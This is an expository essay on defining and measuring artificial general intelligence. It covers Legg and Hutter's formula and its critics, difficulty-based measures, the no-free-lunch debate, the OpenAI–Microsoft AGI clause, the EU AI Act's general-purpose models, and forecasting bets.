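In Li's experiment, adjusting parameters produced an internal Othello board that no programmer had put there. Yet people often dismiss language models by saying that they only calculate which word is likely to come next. Roitblat's version is that people provide the data, the design and the goals, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. This is a roughly accurate description of training, but one could say just as accurately that a child's brain only adjusts the connections between its cells, and nobody thinks this shows that children do not learn.

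Even Searle, who regarded brains as thinking machines, objected only to the idea that a program alone could be enough for thought. Being a mechanism therefore cannot disqualify a machine from being intelligent unless it disqualifies us too. Turing remarked that once we find out a thing's rules, we are no longer tempted to see intelligence in it, but this would happen with any mechanism we came to understand, including an intelligent one.

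A machine's mechanism can still be a good reason to doubt its abilities, because it indicates what the machine will do in untested cases. A stored answer fails when the question changes, and the faulty street map fails when a road closes. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add the way schools teach, but that is no reason to doubt its ability if its method works for sums that are new to the model.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) proposes a more ambitious mechanism criterion with 23 structural requirements drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is that a system's symbols must be connected with things in the world. Bakshi argues that benchmark scores cannot show that a system meets these requirements. However, a requirement stays on the list only if a system without it would be unable to acquire skills in some substantial range of fields. A system that acquired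 skills in all those fields would either meet the requirement or show that the requirement did not belong on the list. Broad enough behaviour would therefore show whether a system meets the criterion.

The exception is a system, like those Block and Searle each imagined, whose mechanism is wrong but whose behaviour never fails. When asked what he would say if people turned out to work like his look-up machine, Block was not sure, but thought he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent, if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads. His confidence that the machine has only the intelligence of a toaster therefore rests partly on an empirical belief, well supported by psychology, that people do not work by look-up table.

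## Mathematical measures of generality, 1997–2026

### The coining of "AGI"

Newell and Simon had written about general intelligent action, but in the 1990s researchers had no agreed name for a machine capable of it. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland is the first person known to have used the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future arms races. He meant AI systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a person's intelligence, such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people, because he feared arms factories and armies that never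 tire or refuse to fight.

Another group arrived at the same term independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The field was unfashionable. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought you were a "nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines.

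The new term set this aim apart from narrow systems such as Deep Blue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for much the same aim, but Goertzel disliked the implication that existing systems were weak, since Deep Blue was strong at chess, and he knew that Searle had given the phrase another meaning. He liked the new term's echo of the "g factor" in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is a statistical summary of this tendency. Machines show the tendency much less. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not indicate ability at anything else, so a measure of a machine's generality has to cover many tasks directly.

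Goertzel admitted that "general" was a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. Goertzel (2007) had placed AGI research between narrow AI, which is easier in practice, and "totally general" AI, which is easier mathematically.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The best-known work on the totally general kind, Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence*, appeared the same year (2007). Legg and Hutter surveyed psychologists' definitions, condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed that statement as a formula.

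An agent here is anything that acts, such as a program or a person. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a capable agent should notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this form, because the rewards define the goal.

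The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. It is infinite.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
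- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Some environments must count more than others, because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure on which agents that prefer simple explanations would do well on average.

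A simplified version with only three environments shows how the formula behaves. A specialist agent earns the full reward in the simplest environment and none in the other two, while an all-rounder earns half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.5 |
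| Third | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.16** |

The specialist wins although it can do only one thing, so a higher score need not mean greater breadth.

This is consistent with Legg and Hutter's claim that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. The highest possible score in the toy version is about 0.316, and an agent can exceed 0.3125 only by earning some reward in all three environments. An agent therefore needs breadth to score near the maximum, but at lower scores a narrow agent can beat a broad one.

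Legg and Hutter also point out that Deep Blue would score very low, below a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. Most critics of Deep Blue would want this result, but the formula gives it partly because Deep Blue is narrow and partly because chess is complicated to describe. The specialist in the table is just as narrow but scores well because its one environment is simple. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only about 10^−301 to an agent's score. An agent could therefore get very close to the maximum score without being able to play chess or do any other particular job of similar complexity.

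Legg and Hutter were unsure how a person would score. People can spot simple patterns, but much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the senses, so Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

### The choice of programming language

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all. For the same reason, nobody can build AIXI, the hypothetical agent Hutter had defined earlier, which achieves the highest possible score.

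Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test, and that it could guide approximate tests. Legg and Veness built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a very small programming language, used them as environments, and averaged each agent's rewards. The learning algorithms they tested ranked in roughly the order that researchers would have expected.

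But the length of a program depends on the language, which people choose. Legg and Hutter called this the choice of reference machine. It hardly matters for many purposes, because switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most the length of a translator, which is negligible for a program of a million bits. In the universal intelligence formula, however, each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose that in another language the three environments in the table take 8, 4 and 2 bits instead of 2, 4 and 8. The specialist's score falls from 0.25 to 0.004, while the all-rounder's stays at 0.16, so their ranking reverses.

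Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of language could alter rankings, but expected it to make little difference to highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that without this restriction the choice can largely determine an agent's score. They described an environment where one first action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and all the others lead to "heaven", with full reward for ever. They then constructed a language that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Any agent that takes the wrong first action scores close to zero, however well it does elsewhere, and this can happen to AIXI. In a similarly constructed language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

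AIXI needs its own programming language to assign probabilities to environments before it has made any observations. With a bad choice of language, it initially assigns a probability close to 1 to losing all future reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It then follows that policy unless its expected future reward is already close to zero, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the error.

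These languages are contrived, but nobody has managed to say which languages are natural so that the others can be excluded. Leike and Hutter hoped that their results would help researchers do this. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Researchers could require a short translator to some standard language, but somebody would have to choose the standard. The measure would then depend on a choice of language, much as a benchmark depends on a choice of questions, although Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid tying intelligence to any culture or species. In practice, agents of very different ability will probably rank in the same order in most ordinary languages.

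Even once the language is fixed, the weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule about what to believe when several explanations fit the evidence, and it is not obvious why it should also decide how much each environment counts towards an agent's score. An employer choosing between two agents would presumably care more about useful environments than simple ones.

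Block's objection also applies to the formula. Leike and Hutter proved that, in a version of the measure where later rewards count for less, a look-up table of AIXI's first moves can score almost as highly as AIXI. The measure depends only on behaviour, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two.

The verbal definition has lasted better than the formula. Bakshi still used it in 2026, combining it with Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency to form the working definition behind his 23 requirements.

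### From complexity to difficulty

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has spent much of his career trying to turn ideas like these into usable tests. In 2010 he and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" intelligence test. They replaced K with a computable measure of complexity that takes account of a program's running time as well as its length. They also balanced the rewards so that random actions would earn zero on average, because rewards that an agent gets whatever it does are no evidence of its intelligence. The test begins with simple environments and little time, then adjusts the difficulty of each new environment according to how well the agent did in the last. The examiner can stop at any moment and take an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. In principle, the test can therefore handle agents of widely different speed and intelligence.

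In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified version to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The two got similar scores, which suggested that Legg and Hutter's doubt about how people would score was well founded, but nobody concluded that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. The environments were abstract patterns of symbols, so people could make little use of what they knew about the world, and the team questioned whether to test on randomly generated environments.

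Hernández-Orallo later put difficulty at the centre of his approach. Legg and Hutter had noted that difficulty differs from complexity, since an intricate environment that always gives full reward is complex but easy. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo, Bao Sheng Loe and colleagues argued that any agent with limited resources must fail at some tasks, so a general agent is one that succeeds at nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They plotted each agent's success rate against task difficulty and defined capability as the area under the curve. They defined generality as one divided by the spread of difficulties over which the curve falls, so a sharper fall means greater generality.

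Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. Another solves half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first agent's success rate drops from 100% to zero at difficulty 5, so its spread is zero and its generality is as high as it can be. The second agent's spread is 5, which gives a generality of 0.2. You can predict whether the first agent will solve a task from the task's difficulty alone, but to predict the second agent's result you would also need to know what kind of task it is.

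This metric solves the problem in the earlier table by measuring breadth separately, so success in one area doesn't make up for failure in another. The researchers applied it to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that some individuals had high capability but low generality, while others had the reverse.

The result depends on which tasks go into the plot and on who judges their difficulty. On a test that contains only chess problems, a chess program may have a perfectly sharp curve and count as fully general. If the test also includes translation and cookery, the same program counts as a specialist. If researchers rate difficulty by how many people fail a task, a machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers but miscounts the chairs in a photograph will look erratic. People might look erratic under a different rating.

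In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replaced a single scale of difficulty with 18 scales for the demands a question can make. The scales cover abilities (such as reasoning, attention and judging what other people think), several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. Each scale starts at 0 and has a written description of every level. A language model used the descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then estimated 15 language models' ability on each scale as the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time.

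The ratings exposed faults in some benchmarks. One meant to measure logical reasoning also required a good deal of knowledge, so a wrong answer could be due to a lack of either. Another, on reasoning about time, had hardly any easy or hard questions. The ratings also helped to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, including questions from benchmarks that the predictor was not trained on. For leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, about 88% of the predictions were correct.

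The best evidence for the demand scales is that they predict new results, and the earlier measures had little comparable evidence. However, people chose the 18 demands, drawing largely on what psychologists know about human minds, so the scales lack the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted. The scales also produce a list of abilities, a kind of profile that other researchers have since used to define AGI, and leave open how to combine those abilities into one judgement about generality.

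None of these measures has become the standard. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the anytime test among the attempts at a more general measure, but acknowledges that the field has no generally accepted empirical test.

### No free lunch

Some researchers think there is nothing to measure, because no intelligence is general. They often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. The theorem implies that every method does equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning.

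For example, a learner might see the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. There are eight possible strings, and each two-digit beginning is followed by 0 in one of them and by 1 in another. Any rule the learner follows will therefore be right in exactly four of the eight cases, whether it expects patterns to continue or to break.

The theorem applies only if all problems count equally. In the real world, patterns continue far more often than they would by chance, so a learner that expects them to continue has an advantage in most situations people meet. Legg and Hutter's weights reflect the same assumption, since they favor simple environments, which have regular patterns. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is better than all others at every conceivable problem, but it still allows one that is good at everything people do.

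Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, rely on the theorem but add an argument about resources. A system with finite energy that has to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none of it to each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat it. They doubt that an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry could fold proteins as well as the best protein-folding system.

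This restates Newell's trade-off between power and breadth, and it is partly convincing where tasks have little in common. But the argument about energy assumes that each task needs its own share. A child who has learned to read does not have to learn again to read history or recipes. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and can do harm in other cases. How much breadth reduces performance is therefore an empirical question about particular tasks. A system can also be general without outperforming specialists, as people are.

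### LeCun and Hassabis

Goldfeder and colleagues would dispute the last example. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long held that human intelligence is highly specialised. In a December 2025 interview, he said that general intelligence does not exist, and that people think their own intelligence is general only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

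Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. He called a system general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought the brain and the large AI models of the day were general in this sense. He also found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and built airliners.

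LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported his usage with a calculation. Suppose that the optic nerve carries a million signals, each of them on or off. A visual task is a rule that gives a yes or no for every possible pattern of signals. There are 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and storing an arbitrary rule takes one bit for each. The connections in a brain can store perhaps 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible rules.

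The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of these rules are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn. No physical machine could store them, and nobody has a use for them. By this standard, a person, a thermostat and any future AI would all be about equally narrow, and we couldn't use the word "general" to tell them apart.

Hassabis's definition has the opposite fault. If the ability to learn anything with unlimited time and memory were enough, almost every computer since the 1940s would qualify as general once it had a simple learning program. Turing's argument about digital computers implies that even the computer that ran Deep Blue could have run a program that learns languages, given enough storage. Goldfeder and colleagues raise the related objection that even if brains are universal in Turing's sense, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can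 handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Most people who call human beings general mean that an ordinary person can learn to do a wide variety of useful things within a lifetime, a claim that falls between the two. Neither the theorem nor the optic nerve counts against this claim, and it does not follow from universality.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people as a whole are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him easily, so they conclude that he is good only by human standards. This shows that the human level is far from the highest possible, as Goertzel and others had always assumed, but it doesn't show that human intelligence is narrow, since someone can be broad and mediocre at once. Echolocation, which some animals perform far better than people can, is a better example because hardly any human training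 would supply that ability.

### Adaptability in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues propose giving up AGI as a goal. They argue that a goal for the field should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that existing definitions fail at least one of these conditions. Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system can do well in all computable environments. Definitions that refer to human abilities are not consistent, because they call those abilities general when they are not. OpenAI's definition, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is not measurable, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

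Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. SAI is measured by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but object to his use of the word "general" and to his comparison with human intelligence.

The emphasis on learning avoids one difficulty, since a system need not have every skill in advance, but the others remain. To measure how fast a system adapts, somebody has to choose the tasks, and the list of tasks to learn grows as the list of tasks to perform does. The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning, so no system adapts fastest to everything. Goldfeder and colleagues deal with this by requiring only useful tasks beyond the human range, but they leave "useful" undefined. A single system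 that could learn to outdo people at any human task would be at least as broad as most definitions of AGI require. If it does this by creating a separate specialist for each task, the breadth belongs to whatever creates the specialists, as with DeepMind's general algorithm, which produced a separate network for each game.

### General at what, and with what resources

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a way to score performance, and limits on computing power, memory, time and data. A system's generality is its average score on tasks drawn at random from that distribution, within those limits. A stricter version uses the score that the system reaches on all but a small fraction of the tasks.

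People who object that a general system should be able to solve any problem must limit which problems count, because no computer can solve some of them, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The meaning of their claim then depends on the limits they choose. In Majumdar's view, "human-level" does not set those limits, because people differ greatly in education and tools, and human abilities fit the particular tasks that people's surroundings present.

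He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can turn a system that qualifies as AGI into one that does not. This partly reflects the use of a pass mark. Suppose the standard is success on 95% of tasks and a system achieves exactly that. Replacing one task in a hundred with a task it fails may lower its score to 94%, so that it no longer qualifies even though its abilities are the same. Its average score, however, can never fall by more than the share of tasks replaced.

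A slight change to *every* task is more serious. Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems. The new problems were close to the originals by any ordinary measure of similarity, yet some models did far worse on them. A good average on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about a similar set unless somebody has checked that small changes don't lower scores.

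Majumdar's last result is that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI, even after someone has specified the tasks and the budget. His argument resembles Rice's theorem, which says that no program can answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. A system cannot reliably certify itself either. Engineers can still estimate one system's success rate by testing it on a random sample of tasks from a stated distribution, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows.

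## General AI in contracts, law and wagers, 2018–2026

Majumdar points out that "AGI" means little until someone specifies the tasks and limits. This matters in practice when money or a legal duty depends on the word, and since 2018 companies, regulators and gamblers have had to decide how much to specify.

### The charter definition

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers the breadth and level of a system's performance, but not how it learns or whether it understands anything. The charter includes no test for whether a system meets the definition.

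To check whether a system is "highly autonomous", an examiner would have to measure how long it can work without help and how often it succeeds, and each result depends on the other. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that the independent working time of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Working alone for longer is also not always better. When OpenAI asked an earlier model to build a job-search website for someone changing career, it worked silently for over 13 minutes. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. Astra was less autonomous on a strict reading, but its question was sensible.

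The plural "systems" is also ambiguous. If a collection of systems can qualify, a thousand specialist programs might together count as AGI, though none of them is general.

The definition does not specify which humans a system must outperform, or whether speed and cost count. An average accountant is much easier to outperform than the best one. A program that drafts a contract in a minute for a few pence outperforms a lawyer on speed and cost, even if the contract is slightly worse. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test in which experienced professionals compared models' work with other professionals' work without knowing which was which. It covered 44 occupations, but the tasks were self-contained and needed only a computer, so it measured quality better than autonomy and left out physical work.

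"Most" could refer to hours, jobs or wages. An economy might have 60 cleaners who each earn $20,000 a year and 40 office workers who each earn $60,000. A system that outperformed every office worker but no cleaners would cover 67% of the work by wages and 40% by jobs.

The charter does not say whether "economically valuable" work means the work of 2018 or whatever people still pay for on the day of the test. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and machines now do most of what they did. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall, so if the test uses the work of its own day, the standard can rise without anyone changing the definition.

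OpenAI has also used looser wordings. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and in a court filing OpenAI (2025) called it AI "with the ability to outperform humans". Read literally, even a pocket calculator could meet the second description, because it outperforms humans at arithmetic. Such looseness would matter a great deal in a contract, though it hardly matters in a passing description of the company's mission.

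OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Applying this condition would require forecasting when a rival will reach AGI, which nobody has yet worked out how to measure.

### The Microsoft clause

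Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The deal excluded AGI. According to OpenAI, as quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft agreed that AGI, and decisions about how to govern it, would belong to OpenAI's nonprofit and "the rest of humanity". The reasoning was presumably that an investor should not control a machine able to do most of the world's work.

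The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Verge (2026) reported that it defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter. However, the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter uses the plural, so a collection of specialized systems is harder to count as AGI.

The definition was still vague, so it mattered who applied it. Fortune (2024) quoted OpenAI's statement that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". Declaring AGI would have excluded the new technology from Microsoft's licences, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to do so. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025).

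In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, asks whether AGI had come to mean just that much profit. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the figure as an addition to the old wording, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most valuable work.

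On its own, the profit figure would have been a poor test of generality. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, largely by selling advertisements, while a general system might earn little if competitors had similar ones. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, since OpenAI could not cut them off by declaring AGI before its systems could generate enough profit to pay them in full. Even as an accounting rule, it was not entirely objective, because somebody would have had to estimate the profits that the systems *could* generate.

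Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also made fewer of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's verdict. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once AGI was verified. Its access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

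Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without giving details.

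Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI condition with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement.

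| Terms | Who decides that AGI exists | What Microsoft loses if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Rights to the new technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, but only if its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | Rights to the new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

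Fixed dates removed an argument that neither company could be sure of winning. They also ended what remained of the clause's original purpose, since if OpenAI builds AGI by any definition in 2028, Microsoft can use it until 2032. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the new terms appeared, repeated that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

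*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. The profit threshold is good evidence for the economic claim. The charter's definition is weaker evidence, because OpenAI wrote it before the Microsoft deal and its vagueness later became a problem for both companies.

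No court has settled what AGI means. Musk asked a California court in February 2024 to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, but he withdrew the suit in June. His later suit, which made the contract public, failed because he filed it too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

AGI still figures in a legal duty. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important to be a rule that, in safety and security decisions, directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Directors can obey this rule without deciding whether AGI has arrived, so it depends much less on a precise definition than Microsoft's licences did.

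### General-purpose models in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also imposes duties based on generality, but sets a much lower standard. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. Since August 2025, companies that release such models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law.

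The Act does not define how much generality is significant. As a rough guide, its preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as significantly general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data without relying on human labels. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

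A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations by this estimate, so it would meet the guideline too.

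The amount of computation is only a proxy for generality, and the guidelines give examples of large models that are not general-purpose. One took 10^24 operations to train, which exceeds the threshold, and generates text, but it only transcribes speech. Models that only play chess or video games, or only simulate the weather, are also excluded, however much computation went into them. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks.

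The EU's AI Act attaches legal consequences to the old distinction between narrow and general systems. It can classify present language models as general, without calling them AGI, because it requires only that a model perform its tasks "competently", with no comparison to people. The category therefore includes both GPT-3 and the strongest models of late 2026, although the differences between them matter a great deal to anyone asking whether AGI exists. The Act deals with some of those differences through a separate category for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations.

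Computation is a useful criterion because a developer can estimate it before training and without choosing a benchmark, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative by Burden and colleagues, who would classify models by abilities such as comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning. That would follow the Act's wording more closely, but regulators would have to agree on tests.

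Sun and colleagues found that regulations often define special kinds of model, such as general-purpose ones, without first defining "model". They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system also includes components such as an interface. The distinction affects who is responsible for a product's output. In a case about the chatbot app AlienChat, a Chinese court blamed the app's developers for obscene output, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components the developers had added elicited it. The distinction also matters for generality. A company can build an assistant that handles only recipes on top of a model that can handle almost any topic. Under the Act, the model remains general-purpose even though the product is narrow.

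### A forecasting question

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict the answers to questions whose authors set the conditions in advance. One question, from 2020, is when the first "weakly general" AI system will exist. To qualify, a single system must meet four conditions and be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a mathematics problem or report on its progress in a game. This unity requirement excludes a bundle of specialist systems more clearly than OpenAI's charter did.

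| Condition | Relevant result | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games | The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, and its tests were longer |
| Score 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, such as Winogrande | GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 | Newer models very likely score higher, but may have trained on the answers |
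| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in 2023 | Models that train on web text have probably seen many more than ten exams |
| Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Go-Explore, a game-playing program, mastered the game by 2019 | It needed thousands of hours of simulated play |

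Winograd schemas are sentences devised to test whether a system has common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the system has to work out what "it" refers to.

These results come from different systems, so together they do not satisfy the question. The condition on SAT exams may be the hardest for a language model to meet. It was meant to ensure that the system could solve unfamiliar problems, but the question's writers apparently did not foresee in 2020 that the leading systems would learn from web text. A model could therefore fail this condition even if it were far better at mathematics than the question requires.

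Each condition was reasonable to ask of a machine in 2020. Three are exams or conversations that last a few hours at most, and none requires a system to do useful work, remember what it learned last month or handle physical objects. A companion question sets a higher standard for general AI, with requirements including a two-hour Turing test with expert judges and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The model car adds a test of physical skill, although failing it would not show that a person lacks general intelligence.

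### The Marcus–Brundage wager

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI's policy team. They listed ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
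4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

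If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even.

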